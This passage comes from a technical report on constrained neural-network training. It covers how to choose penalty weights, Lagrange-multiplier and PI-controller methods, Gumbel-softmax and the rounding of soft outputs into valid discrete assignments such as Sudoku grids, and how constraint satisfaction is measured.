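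The choice of rounding also matters. In a task where the network learns digits from being told whether a given digit appears among five images, rounding the probabilities gave 95.0% accuracy. Rounding the raw scores at zero gave 51.1% on average, with a standard deviation of 24.9 percentage points between runs. Setting the derivative to zero for raw scores outside the range −1 to 1 raised accuracy to 88.0%.

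## Setting the weight of the penalty

If the penalty weight is too low, the network learns to violate the constraint when that lowers the task loss, and if it is too high, the network satisfies the constraint but performs poorly on the task.

### A large enough weight on a finite set

If the set of possible outputs is finite, a large enough weight always gives the penalised problem the same minimisers as the constrained one. Suppose the task loss of a row of digits lies between 2 and 10, valid rows have no penalty, and every invalid row has a penalty of at least 1. With any weight above 8, the range of the task loss, an invalid row has a total loss above 2 + 8 = 10, while a valid row has a total loss of at most 10. The row with the lowest total loss is therefore valid, and since valid rows have no penalty, it also has the lowest task loss of any valid row.

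A smaller weight is often enough. *Scalable Determination of Penalization Weights for Constrained Optimizations on Approximate Solvers* (Alessandroni, Ramos-Calderer and colleagues, 2026) sets the weight using one valid output and a lower bound on the task loss. Suppose a known valid row has a loss of 6, the lower bound is 2, and every invalid row has a penalty of at least 1. Any weight above 6 − 2 = 4 then gives every invalid row a total loss above 6. The weight also depends on the scale of the penalty. A single duplicate in a group of nine has an entropy shortfall of only 0.154, so adding at least 4 to the loss requires a weight of about 26.

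Even on a finite set, a very large weight makes good solutions harder to find. Suppose exactly k switches must be on, and a search program flips one switch at a time. To get from one valid solution to another, it has to pass through an invalid one with k − 1 or k + 1 switches on. Kužel, Koniorczyk and Povh (2026), in *Linear and Quadratic Penalties for Cardinality Constraints in Unconstrained Binary Optimization*, point out that a squared count penalty adds its full weight to the objective at that intermediate step. Simulated annealing accepts a rise of ΔE in the objective with probability e^(−ΔE/T), so at temperature T = 1 it accepts a rise of 3 about 5% of the time but a rise of 10 only about 0.005% of the time.

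Alessandroni and colleagues measured the effect of the penalty weight on Fujitsu's Digital Annealer, a special-purpose optimisation machine. As they raised the weight, the machine's outputs changed from mostly invalid to mostly valid. Raising it further made the valid solutions steadily worse. The best weights were close to the transition, and a weight chosen naively to be safe was several orders of magnitude too high.

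### Why a trained network is different

The guarantee for finite sets compares whole discrete outputs, but a network is trained on soft ones, which can violate a rule by an arbitrarily small amount. Suppose a switch must be off, but the task loss is (1 − p)², which is lowest when the switch is on. With the penalty p², the total is

(1 − p)² + weight × p².

Suppose the total loss is (1 − p)² + weight × p². If p can only be 0 or 1, the total is 1 at p = 0 and equals the weight at p = 1, so any weight above 1 turns the switch off. If p can take any value in between, the minimum is at p = 1/(1 + weight), which is 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01 for weights of 1, 9 and 99 and never reaches zero for any finite weight. If the penalty is p instead of p², the minimum is exactly zero for every weight of 2 or more.

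More generally, a linear penalty on violations can give the exact constrained solution at a finite weight, but a squared one usually does so only as the weight goes to infinity, as *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon, 2026) explains. Rounding would set the switch correctly at p = 0.1, but it is less reliable when several undecided variables have to agree.

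Gradient descent also searches only locally. The squared count penalty has zero gradient at the uniform Sudoku table, so a larger weight has no effect there. When an invalid row is a local minimum of the entropy pair, raising both weights together only deepens that minimum.

Finally, a trained network uses the same parameters for every input, and its loss is an average over the training examples. One wrong digit in an otherwise solved 9×9 grid gives an entropy penalty of 0.462, but if it is the only error in 1,000 grids, it adds less than 0.0005 to the average. Changing the parameters to correct this grid may cause errors in others. A search program can use a different penalty weight for each instance, but a network is usually trained with one penalty weight for the whole training set.

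### The case against fixed weights

Ramirez and colleagues argue that a fixed weight is often the wrong default for a requirement that is not negotiable. Their first reason is that there may be no weight for which the penalised problem has the right solution. They demonstrate this with the problem

minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, for x between 0 and π/2.

When ε = 0.5, the solution is the largest permitted x, because cosine falls over this interval and sine rises. This is x = π/6 ≈ 0.524, where cos x = 0.866. With a fixed weight c, the penalised problem is to minimise cos x + c sin x. The second derivative, −cos x − c sin x, is negative inside the interval, so the curve is concave and its minimum is at one of the ends. The objective equals 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2.

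- If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x = 1 and the constraint is violated.
- If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which satisfies the constraint with room to spare but has a cosine of 1 instead of 0.866.
- If c is exactly 1, the two ends tie.

No weight c makes minimization return π/6. At c = 0.577, the slope at π/6 is zero, but the curve has its maximum there, 1.155.

This result depends on penalising sin x even where it is below 0.5. If we penalise only the violation, max(0, sin x − 0.5), every weight above 1.73 gives exactly x = π/6. Penalising the squared violation comes close, with sin x ≈ 0.531 at a weight of 10 and 0.503 at a weight of 100. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt such classical penalty methods from their criticism.

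The exemption covers most of the penalties in the previous sections, which are zero when the rule holds and positive when it doesn't. It does not cover terms that keep rewarding a network after it has satisfied the rule. With the group entropy for ten nurses and nine slots, for example, the loss keeps falling after the entropy passes that of a valid schedule. The expected number of active L0 gates is also excluded because it has no target value.

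The second reason is that tuning the penalty weight requires repeated training runs. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small classifier of handwritten digits with L0 gates and wanted at most 50% of its weights to be active, to within one percentage point. They tried two extreme penalty weights and then repeatedly halved the interval between them on a logarithmic scale. Each row below is a full training run.

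| Penalty weight | Active weights (%) | Training accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 84.5 | 99.97 |
| 1 | 25.3 | 99.97 |
| 0.0316 | 68.1 | 99.96 |
| 0.178 | 54.2 | 100.00 |
| 0.422 | 39.0 | 100.00 |
| 0.274 | 46.9 | 99.99 |
| 0.221 | 50.5 | 99.99 |

The search took seven runs, and the last is still slightly over the limit. However, the task is so easy that the accuracy hardly changes, so the run with 46.9% would have worked as well. Larger networks can be harder to control. *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (Gallego-Posada, Ramirez et al., 2022) reports an image classifier in which more than 80% of the gates stayed active over several orders of magnitude of the penalty weight, after which the share dropped abruptly to below 40%.

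In another test, Ramirez and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate 400 points, half of them in each class, while requiring its average predicted probability for class 0 to be at least 70%. This requirement conflicts with the labels, so some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. They tried 20 weights from 0 to 100, and none brought the average within a percentage point of 70%. A weight of 1 gave an average of 54% and an accuracy of 99.5%, and the next weight, 2.15, gave an average of 75% and an accuracy of 74%. From a weight of 10 upwards, the classifier assigned nearly every point to class 0 and was right half the time. They concede that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might well find a suitable weight.

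Their third reason is accountability. A limit such as "at most 50% active" is either met or not, and anyone who relaxes it has to change the number openly. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning.

### Adjusting the weight during training

Ramirez and colleagues use the Lagrangian approach as their example of an alternative. It replaces the fixed weight with a Lagrange multiplier that changes during training. For a rule of the form g ≤ ε, the multiplier λ usually starts at zero, and each iteration has three steps.

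1. Measure g − ε, which is positive if the current outputs violate the rule and negative if they satisfy it with room to spare.
2. Add this number, times a step size, to λ. If the result is negative, set λ to zero.
3. Update the network by one step of gradient descent on the task loss plus λ(g − ε).

The weight rises while the rule is violated and falls once the rule is satisfied with slack. For a rule of the form h = 0, the weight can also become negative, because h can be above or below zero.

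On the 70% task, this method came within a percentage point of the target for 15 of the 20 step sizes, with an accuracy of 84.25%. The multiplier settled at 1.83 in most of these runs. A fixed weight of 1.83 would probably also have worked, but nobody could have known that beforehand. The other five step sizes were too small. With a step size of 0.0001 and a violation of 0.2, the multiplier rises to only 0.2 after 10,000 iterations.

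Nandwani, Pathak and colleagues (2019), in *A Primal-Dual Formulation for Deep Learning with Constraints*, apply the method to logical rules about discrete labels, such as which parts of speech an organisation's name can have. They translate each rule into fuzzy logic, add up its violations over the training examples, and give each rule one multiplier. After a warm-up with all multipliers at zero, they take more and more network steps between multiplier updates.

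Their violations are never negative, so satisfied examples cannot offset violated ones, but the multipliers can only rise. A multiplier also doesn't respond to violations that its penalty misses. Under Łukasiewicz logic, one of their two translations, the exactly-one rule has zero violation at (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), so the multiplier doesn't change. Their other translation uses the largest value for *or* and the smallest for *and*, which gives "a or b or c" a value of only ⅓, so the multiplier rises.

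### Oscillation and how to damp it

A multiplier adds up past violations, so after a long period of violation it stays large for some time after the network has satisfied the rule. Training therefore overshoots, the multiplier slowly falls until the network violates the rule again, and the cycle repeats (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024, *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*).

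Gallego-Posada and colleagues reset a multiplier to zero as soon as its rule holds. This prevents overshooting, but a noisy measurement can trigger the reset too early. Sohrabi and colleagues instead use a proportional-integral (PI) controller, a standard device in engineering, which also takes into account whether the violation is growing or shrinking. In its simplest form, the change in the multiplier is

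κᵢ × current violation + κₚ × (current violation − previous violation).

Suppose κᵢ = 0.1, κₚ = 1, and the violation has just fallen from 0.20 to 0.15. The ordinary update would add 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015 to the multiplier. The controller also adds κₚ times the change in the violation, which is −0.05, so the multiplier falls by 0.035 before the network reaches the limit.

Sohrabi and colleagues tested this on an image classifier in which at most 30% of each layer could be active. With the ordinary update, the layers ended up 5 to 28 percentage points below the limit, and test accuracy was 84.1%. With resets, they were 0 to 1.2 points above it, and accuracy was 85.3%. With the controller, they ranged from 1.7 points below the limit to 0.1 above, and accuracy was 86.2%.

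A small batch of examples gives only a noisy estimate of the violation, and the controller amplifies the noise. In a fairness test, Sohrabi and colleagues therefore updated the multipliers only once per pass through the data, using the whole training set, and smoothed the controller's measurements with a moving average. The largest violation was still about 1.7% with both the ordinary update and the controller.

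### The augmented Lagrangian

The controller also solves the cosine problem, on which the ordinary Lagrangian update doesn't converge. For every limit that Ramirez and colleagues tested, including 0.5, it reached the correct x. To see why, it helps to look at an older method, the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared penalty to the multiplier term. For an equality constraint h = 0, the loss is

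task loss + λh + (c/2)h².

In the cosine problem, the constraint holds with equality at the solution, so we can set h = sin x − 0.5. The correct multiplier, 0.577, makes the slope at π/6 zero, but the curvature there is −1.155, so gradient descent moves away from the point. The squared term adds c cos²(π/6) = 0.75c to the curvature, which makes the point a local minimum once c exceeds 1.54. Unlike a squared penalty alone, the multiplier and squared terms together give exactly π/6 at a finite c, because the multiplier term cancels the objective's slope there.

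*Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proves that, for equality constraints, the two methods produce the same sequence of network parameters if κₚ equals c and the starting values match. For inequalities, they converge to the same solutions, though their parameters may differ along the way. The equivalence requires one network step per multiplier update. With several steps per update, as in the method of Nandwani and colleagues, the explicit augmented Lagrangian is the safer choice. In both methods, a larger coefficient reduces oscillation, but one that is too large slows training by making the loss far steeper in some directions than in others.

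These guarantees require the constraint to have a non-zero slope at the solution, but many penalties for discrete rules have zero slope there. In the earlier example of a switch that must be off, the constraint p = 0 has a multiplier of 2, which balances the slope of the task loss. If we write the same constraint as p² = 0, its slope at zero is zero, so no finite multiplier can balance the task loss, and the multiplier grows without bound as p approaches zero. For the same reason, it is better to give each digit total its own constraint, sⱼ − 1 = 0, than to attach one multiplier to the sum of the squared differences, although separate constraints do not remove the interior zeros.

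A multiplier can also reduce the weight needed on discrete problems. Suppose a company must open exactly two of four warehouses. Each costs 4, and every pair of open warehouses saves 1 in transport, so opening none, one, two, three or four costs 0, 4, 7, 9 or 10. With a squared count penalty alone, the weight must exceed 3, because opening one warehouse costs 3 less than opening two. If we add a multiplier term that subtracts 2.5 for each open warehouse, any weight above 0.5 is enough. A general formula by Kužel and colleagues, which uses only the lowest cost for each number of warehouses, guarantees that any weight above 1 is enough. In their experiments on choosing k nodes of a graph with as few connections as possible, the penalty strategy mattered almost as much as the solver, and methods that adjusted the penalty repeatedly were the most efficient.

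Adaptive weights don't guarantee that a trained network satisfies its rules. Wiedemann and colleagues trained small networks to fit a curve that must never decrease, with 100 random starts per method, and checked each curve at 10,000 points. Only 2 runs had no violations with a linear penalty whose weight rose during training, 2 with the ordinary Lagrangian, and 73 with the augmented Lagrangian. They explain that a violation penalty has no gradient where the rule already holds, so later training steps can push the curve back into violation. Their own method trains a second network whose outputs always satisfy the rule, and pulls the curve's slope towards those outputs. All 100 of its runs were free of violations, but accuracy was slightly lower.

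### When a fixed weight is reasonable

Ramirez and colleagues discuss several objections to their position. A penalty is the more natural choice for a preference without a clear threshold, such as a general preference for smaller networks. Fixed weights are also simple and often give acceptable results after moderate tuning. The extra computation for multipliers is a weak objection, since it added only 5.2% to the training time on the 70% task and 1.6% on the sparsity task. A more serious objection is that constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and damping it introduces new settings to tune. Ramirez and colleagues reply that the penalised problem is just as noisy and non-convex, and that a badly chosen step size at least leaves the target unchanged.

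They also acknowledge that a network that satisfies a constraint on its training data may violate it on new data, a weakness that penalties share. This somewhat weakens the case for using multipliers with the discrete rules in this report, because a multiplier controls an average over training examples, while a hard constraint applies to every output.

A fixed weight is therefore a sensible start if the penalty measures only violations and the rules don't conflict with the correct answers. In a Sudoku with a unique solution, the correct grid minimises both the task loss and the penalty, so the weight affects the course of training but not the ideal solution. If the rule and the task conflict, as on the 70% task, an adaptive weight is worth the extra effort.

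### Constraint-aware gradient descent and rising weights

In Deep Reasoning Networks, Chen and colleagues adjust weights more simply. Ordinary training draws examples at random, but sixteen cells from sixteen different Sudokus contain no complete row, so the program could not compute any group entropy. Their constraint-aware gradient descent builds a graph in which each data point is a node and an edge joins any two that share a constraint, then draws whole connected components of this graph. For the handwritten 4×4 puzzles, each component is one puzzle with 16 cells.

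For every batch, the program computes the network's outputs, adjusts the penalty weights and thresholds according to how well the outputs satisfy the constraints, and takes a gradient step. The check can be discrete, such as counting phases or repeated digits. In the X-ray problem, the rules connect all the measurements on a plate, too many for one batch. The program therefore samples a path of neighbouring measurements and enforces only the constraints along it. Over many batches, these paths approximate the full set of rules.

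An even simpler option is a rising schedule, which starts training with a low weight, so that the task loss can determine most of the choices, and then increases the weight in stages. A common rule for the augmented Lagrangian raises the weight only if the violation has not shrunk enough since the last stage. *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (2021) notes in its review of such methods that convergence is guaranteed only under suitable conditions. With the entropy pair, for example, raising the cell weight too early can lock wrong digits in place.

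Both approaches normally use the same weight for similar instances. *Self-Supervised Primal-Dual Learning for Constrained Optimization* (2022) instead trains a second network to predict multipliers for each instance, so a difficult instance can have larger multipliers than an easy one. Training alternates between this network and the one that proposes solutions, and updates a penalty coefficient after each round.

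### Signs of a weight that is too low or too high

The task loss, the penalty and the share of valid decoded outputs need separate curves, because the total loss can improve while any one of them gets worse. The following patterns help diagnose problems.

| What happens in training | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The task loss falls, but the penalty stays high and decoded outputs break the rule | The weight is too low | Raise it in stages |
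| The penalty is close to zero, but decoded outputs still break the rule | The penalty has an interior zero | Change the penalty, since a higher weight won't help |
| Outputs satisfy a limit with plenty of room, and accuracy drops | The weight is too high, or the term rewards more than the rule requires | Lower the weight or penalise only violations |
| Outputs are valid but nearly the same for every input | The weight is too high or rose too early | Start lower and raise it later |
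| The violation and the multiplier swing up and down | The multiplier reacts too late | Add damping or reduce its step size |
| The multiplier keeps growing | The network cannot satisfy the rule, or the constraint has no slope at the solution | Check the rules for contradictions, then rewrite the constraint |

A multiplier that keeps growing can also harm training on the task itself. *Sufficiently Accurate Model Learning for Planning* (2021) shows a run in which the multiplier keeps rising while the network violates a constraint, and the task loss can rise with it until the network meets the constraint again. With a fixed weight, the same conflict is easier to miss because the penalty levels off above zero.

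## Turning soft outputs into a discrete assignment

Even with a well-chosen penalty weight, a trained network outputs probabilities, while a puzzle or timetable needs definite values. Taking the most likely value in each cell can create duplicates even when the penalty is close to zero. Training can reduce this problem by pushing the outputs towards one-hot, but decoding must resolve any uncertainty that remains.

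### Pushing outputs towards one-hot during training

The simplest tool is a temperature τ, which divides the network's scores before the softmax. The table below shows the effect of four temperatures on the scores 1.95, 0, 0 and 0. The last column is the derivative of the largest probability p with respect to its own score, p(1 − p)/τ.

| Temperature | Output | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0.47, 0.18, 0.18, 0.18) | 0.12 |
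| 1 | (0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10) | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | (0.94, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02) | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | (0.999, 0.0004, 0.0004, 0.0004) | 0.005 |

As the temperature τ falls, the gradient first grows and then vanishes, except at ties, where it keeps growing. If two digits each have probability 1/2, the derivative is 1/(4τ), which is 0.25 at τ = 1 and 5 at τ = 0.05. At a very low temperature, softmax therefore behaves almost like argmax, with a steep gradient near ties and almost none elsewhere. Annealing avoids this early in training by starting at a high temperature, where every digit still receives a gradient, and lowering it gradually.

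Temperature doesn't change which digit is most likely, so lowering it after training has no effect on argmax decoding. During training, a network can cancel a fixed low temperature by shrinking its scores by the same factor. A penalty with an interior zero does not discourage this.

Gumbel-softmax adds random noise to the scores, as Bagrow and Bongard (2026), in *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, describe. For a categorical output with probabilities πₖ, it computes

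ηₖ = softmax((log πₖ + gₖ)/τ), where gₖ = −log(−log uₖ)

and each uₖ is a random number between 0 and 1. Taking the largest log πₖ + gₖ would give an exact random draw from the categorical output. The softmax replaces that draw with a soft version that has a gradient. With K options, a temperature of at most 1/(K − 1) ensures that the distribution of η has no peak in the interior of the simplex. That limit is 1/3 for four digits and 1/8 for nine. Bagrow and Bongard use the method to choose the layer at which a network should produce its output. They anneal from a high temperature, which trains all the candidate layers, to a low one, which commits to a single layer.

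The noise removes many interior zeros because the program now computes the penalty on nearly one-hot samples. The count penalty is zero for the uniform 4×4 table, but its average over discrete draws from that table is 2.53. For the row with two evenly split cells, the average is 1.

Wang and colleagues point out that the Gumbel-softmax gradient is biased because it is the gradient of the softened loss, not of the expected loss over discrete samples. Lowering the temperature brings the two losses closer together, but then most samples have almost no gradient and a few near ties have a very large one. A policy gradient, the usual method in reinforcement learning, avoids the bias and needs only the loss of each discrete sample, but its high variance slows training.

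Raising the entropy weight during training changes the loss instead of the softmax. The weight on the cell entropies starts small, so that cells can still switch digits, and increases later. The entropy gradient favours the most probable digit, and it fades both at a tie and close to a one-hot output. Raising the weight too far can create the duplicates that the group penalty is meant to prevent. Suppose two cells are both at (0.51, 0.49, 0, 0) and the other two hold 3 and 4. Both cells move back towards an even split if the cell weight is below a quarter of the group weight, and towards the digit 1 if it is above.

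Ichikawa's solver for graph problems uses a similar schedule. Its extra term starts with a negative weight, which favors values between 0 and 1. The weight then rises above zero, which pushes the variables to 0 or 1.

Straight-through rounding, the method behind CL-STE, passes the gradient back as if no rounding had happened. Niculae and colleagues classify this as a surrogate gradient because it is not the derivative of the function that produced the loss. Interior zeros no longer matter, because the program evaluates the penalty only on discrete outputs. But the gradient doesn't reflect how close a decision was. In the example with two cells at (0.51, 0.49, 0, 0), both round to 1, and the product formula pushes both away from 1 and towards 2. If they switch together, it pushes them both back. Noise or a difference between the cells' inputs has to break the symmetry.

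### Largest entry, matching and sampling

Argmax decoding treats each cell separately, so it can produce duplicates even if the table contains enough information to avoid them. Take a row of three cells:

- cell 1: (0.6, 0.3, 0.1)
- cell 2: (0.5, 0.1, 0.4)
- cell 3: (0.1, 0.5, 0.4)

Choosing the most probable value for each cell gives 1 1 2, which repeats 1. A matching algorithm instead finds the permutation with the highest product of probabilities, which here is 1 3 2, with 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.12. The Hungarian algorithm does this in about n³ steps for n cells, so there is little reason to accept duplicates in a single all-different group.

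This no longer works when row and column constraints share cells. In the following 2×2 grid, each row and column must contain a 1 and a 2, and each entry is the probability that its cell contains a 1.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Row 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Matching each row separately gives 1 2 in both rows, so both columns contain a duplicate. Matching each column separately gives 1 1 in the first row and 2 2 in the second. The more probable of the two valid grids has 2 1 above 1 2, which neither method finds. For Sudokus of arbitrary size, deciding whether a partly filled grid has any valid completion is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. (For some constraints, it is possible to split a soft output into a weighted average of valid ones, an option covered in the section on building the constraint into the network.)

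Sampling handles any constraint that is easy to check. The program draws complete outputs, discards the invalid ones and keeps the best of the rest. If each draw is valid with probability t, at least one of m draws is valid with probability 1 − (1 − t)ᵐ. For the uniform row of four, t is 9.4%, and 20 draws include a valid one 86% of the time. For a whole 4×4 Sudoku with uniform cells, only 288 of about 4.3 billion assignments are valid, so finding one takes about 15 million draws on average.

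### When a low loss proves that a valid output exists

*Erdős Goes Neural* (Karalias and Loukas, 2020) gives a condition that guarantees sampling can succeed. It uses the probabilistic method, associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, which proves that an object exists by showing that a random draw has a positive probability of producing it.

Let f be the cost of a discrete output, which must never be negative, and let β be the penalty weight. The network's loss ℓ has to satisfy

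ℓ ≥ E[f] + β · Pr[violation],

where the expectation and the probability refer to independent draws from the network's output. Since E[f] is at least zero, the probability of a violation is at most ℓ/β. If ℓ is below β, this probability is below 1, so at least one valid output exists. There is also a valid output that costs no more than ℓ. Some draw must have a cost plus penalty no higher than the average, and a violation alone would already add β.

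Their theorem also implies that if β is above the highest possible cost, a draw is valid and costs less than ℓ/(1 − t) with probability at least t. The proof uses Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity with mean ℓ reaches ℓ/(1 − t) with probability at most 1 − t.

As printed, the theorem requires only that ℓ is below β, but the argument also requires ℓ/(1 − t) to be at most β, so t can be at most 1 − ℓ/β. Suppose β = 10 and ℓ = 2. Setting t = 0.5 guarantees that at least half of all draws are valid and have an objective value below 4, and t = 0.8 guarantees that at least 80% are valid and have a value below 10. The printed theorem also allows t = 0.9, which would guarantee that at least 90% of draws are valid. That guarantee fails if every output has an objective value of 0 and 20% of draws are invalid, because the loss is still 2 but only 80% of draws are valid.

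The guarantee applies to a single instance and needs no labelled solution, so a program can check it for every new puzzle. The penalty must always be at least the probability of a violation. The sum of products and the expected distance from the section on cardinality meet this condition, but the count penalty does not. With no task cost and β = 1, the row with two evenly split cells has a sum of products of 0.5, so at least half of the draws are valid. The uniform row has a sum of 1.5, which is too large to guarantee any valid draws, although some exist.

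Karalias and Loukas offer a second construction for limits on a total. They rescale the probabilities so that the expected total lies in the middle of the allowed range, then bound the chance that a draw falls outside it. If 400 to 600 of 1,000 switches may be on, the bound is about 4 × 10⁻⁹. If exactly 500 must be on, the range has no width and the bound is 2, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

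### Rounding one variable at a time

Knowing that a valid output exists does not produce one. Karalias and Loukas find it with the method of conditional expectations, which avoids random draws:

1. Choose an undecided variable.
2. Compute the expected loss with the variable set to 0, and again with it set to 1.
3. Keep the value with the lower loss and move on to the next variable.

The current expected loss is the average of the losses for the two alternatives, weighted by their probabilities, so the lower of the two cannot exceed it. Choosing the lower one at each step therefore never raises the loss. If the loss starts below β, the final discrete output also has a loss below β, so it must be valid.

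Wang and colleagues extend this to losses that are not expectations. They require the loss to be entry-wise concave, meaning that when one variable changes and the rest stay fixed, the loss never falls below the straight line between its values at 0 and 1. Rounding that variable to whichever of 0 and 1 gives the lower loss therefore never increases the loss. If the relaxation meets this condition, the cost is non-negative, and β is above the highest cost of any valid output, then a loss below β guarantees that rounding the variables this way, in any order, gives a valid output that costs no more than the loss.

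The condition is much weaker than ordinary concavity. The product p₁p₂ satisfies it because it is linear in each variable separately. Every expected value under independent draws satisfies it for the same reason, including the sum of products and the expected distance. Wang and colleagues also prove that every function of n binary variables has a relaxation of this kind, although writing it out can require a term for each of the 2ⁿ assignments.

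The plain count penalty fails the test. With four switches at 0.5 and two required, the penalty starts at zero, and rounding any switch raises it to 0.5. The entropy pair, extended to whole cells, passes only if the cell weight is at least 1/n of the group weight. At a cell weight of 0.01, for example, rounding one cell of the uniform row raises the penalty from 0.055 to 0.125. But above 1/n, every invalid one-hot row is a local minimum for training. One way to avoid this conflict is to train with the entropy pair and decode with the sum of products.

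Semantic loss isn't entry-wise concave either, because of its logarithm, but rounding still works. The probability inside the logarithm is linear in each variable, so rounding a variable to the better of its two values never lowers it. For a discrete output, this probability can only be 0 or 1, so if it starts above zero, it ends at 1 and the output is valid. Rounding this way requires the formula to compile into a circuit small enough to evaluate at each step.

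### Greedy rounding

When rounding follows a fixed order, the result can depend heavily on that order. Bu and colleagues instead try every variable with every value at each step, and make the single change that gives the lowest loss. For an entry-wise concave loss, they prove that this procedure can always reach a discrete output whose loss is no higher than at the start and can't be lowered further by changing a single variable. The same holds for categorical outputs, where each step sets a whole cell to one value.

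Greedy rounding and thresholding give different results when four switches each have a value of 0.5 and exactly two must be on. A threshold of 0.5 turns on either all four or none, depending on how the program treats equality, so the count is off by two either way. Greedy rounding lowers the expected distance from the target as follows.

| Step | Switches | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75 |
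| Turn the first on | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Turn the second off | 1, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Turn the third on | 1, 0, 1, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Turn the fourth off | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 |

The program has to break ties in favour of undecided variables. Before the third switch is set, the best available value is 0.5, but the program can also get 0.5 by setting the first switch to 1 again. If it did, it would repeat that step forever.

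Greedy rounding also solves the 2×2 grid. The sum of products falls from 2.16 to 1.44, 0.88, 0.40 and then 0, giving the valid grid that matching did not find. The first step sets the top left cell to 2, although the network gave that value only a 10% probability, because the probabilities in the other three cells together favour it.

A local minimum can be invalid, however. Suppose the network assigns probability 1 to the values 1 2 in both rows. Both columns then contain a duplicate, so the sum of products is 2. Changing any one cell repairs its column but creates a duplicate in its row, so the sum stays at 2 and greedy rounding stops. Reaching a valid grid requires changing both cells of a row at once. The starting loss must still be below β to guarantee a valid result, and a local minimum may also be far from the lowest possible cost.

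With n switches, trying every change requires 2n evaluations of the loss per step. Bu and colleagues derive formulas for how much each change alters the loss, which made decoding 181 to 1,232 times faster in their tests.

### How much the choice of rounding matters

Wang and colleagues trained networks with Gumbel-softmax on three problems and decoded the outputs either by sampling or by rounding one variable at a time. Edge covering requires choosing edges of a 4×4 grid so that every node touches at least one chosen edge, and node matching requires that every node touch exactly one. The weight of an edge is the product of two numbers that the network must read from images. The third problem is to place a fixed number of imprecise components in a circuit with as little error as possible. Lower scores are better on all three problems.

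| | Sampling | Rounding | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge covering | 63.36 | 46.91 | 42.69 |
| Node matching | Hardly any valid draws | 429.39 | 416.01 |
| Circuit, 3 components | 4.87 | 3.24 | 2.77 |
| Circuit, 5 components | 8.03 | 5.86 | 4.74 |
| Circuit, 8 components | 12.65 | 10.62 | 8.56 |

For the two grid problems, sampling used 120 draws and took about 2.5 times as long as rounding. Good rounding does not make up for a poor relaxation, though. On edge covering, a network trained on a naive relaxation and decoded by rounding scored 68.52, worse than the 44.55 scored by one trained on an entry-wise linear relaxation.

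In a separate test, Wang and colleagues varied only the relaxation. The task was to find the largest clique in graphs from Twitter, where a clique is a set of nodes that are all connected to each other. They kept the loss the same at 0 and 1 but made it oscillate in between. The average size of the cliques found fell from 92.6% of the largest clique to 76.8%.

On the same Twitter graphs, Karalias and Loukas found that two networks using a threshold of 0.5 returned sets that were not cliques in 78.1% and 84.7% of cases, compared with none for their own method. Their method was also trained with a different loss, so thresholding may not explain the whole gap. In a graph-partitioning test, they found that the same baseline networks did better with the best of ten samples than with a fixed threshold.

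A further experiment measured how much the network contributes once the decoder enforces the rule. With one attempt per graph, decoding the network's probabilities gave cliques averaging 82.1% of the largest possible size, and decoding random probabilities gave 51.3%. With the best of five attempts, the figures were 90.5% and 76.0%. All of these cliques are valid, so the network's contribution is the difference in size.

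Bu and colleagues compared greedy rounding with fixed-order rounding for the same training objective. On facility location, greedy rounding reduced the total distance by 5 to 11%. The table below shows the results for maximum coverage, where higher is better. The last two columns come from methods that don't use a neural network.

| | Fixed order | Greedy rounding | Greedy algorithm | Random search |
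|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 random sets | 42,820 | 44,623 | 44,313 | 36,875 |
| 1,000 random sets | 84,398 | 89,131 | 88,699 | 70,756 |
| Twitch | 16,094 | 33,828 | 33,822 | 17,757 |
| Railway | 7,305 | 7,607 | 7,603 | 7,334 |

On the Twitch and railway data, the network with fixed-order rounding did worse than four minutes of random search. With greedy rounding, it beat the ordinary greedy algorithm on all four datasets, but by less than 1%, so much of the improvement over fixed-order rounding probably comes from the greedy search itself.

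None of these decoders runs the network again after making a decision. Yang and colleagues had their Sudoku network fill in one cell at a time, running it again after each, and this solved far more puzzles than filling in all the cells at once. Each digit gives the network new information for the next run, but the method requires one run per empty cell.

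## How often trained models satisfy their constraints

Once every variable has a definite value, a short program can check whether the output satisfies the original constraints. Published success rates still vary widely, partly because researchers test on instances of different difficulty and allow very different amounts of search.

### What to measure

For a 9×9 Sudoku, the checker tests whether each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks contains every digit once. It must also confirm that the clues are unchanged, because a valid grid with an altered clue solves a different puzzle. The results include the solve rate and the constraint satisfaction rate, which is the share of individual constraints that hold.

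A model can satisfy most of its constraints and still rarely satisfy all of them at once. In a solved Sudoku grid, changing one digit breaks only three of the 27 constraints. If every test grid had one such mistake, 98.8% of the digits and 88.9% of the constraints would be correct, but the solve rate would be zero. A high satisfaction rate can also be partly due to chance. In 3-SAT, where every clause has three literals, a random assignment satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average. The satisfaction rate is more useful for finding which kind of constraint fails, such as the column constraints when a decoder matches digits to cells in each row separately.

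Many studies compare a model's output with a reference solution instead of checking it against the constraints. This counts some valid answers as failures when a puzzle has more than one solution. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) reports this problem for Maze-Hard, a set of 30×30 mazes, where some predicted paths were valid but differed from the reference path. *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) avoids the problem by using only mazes with a single solution path.

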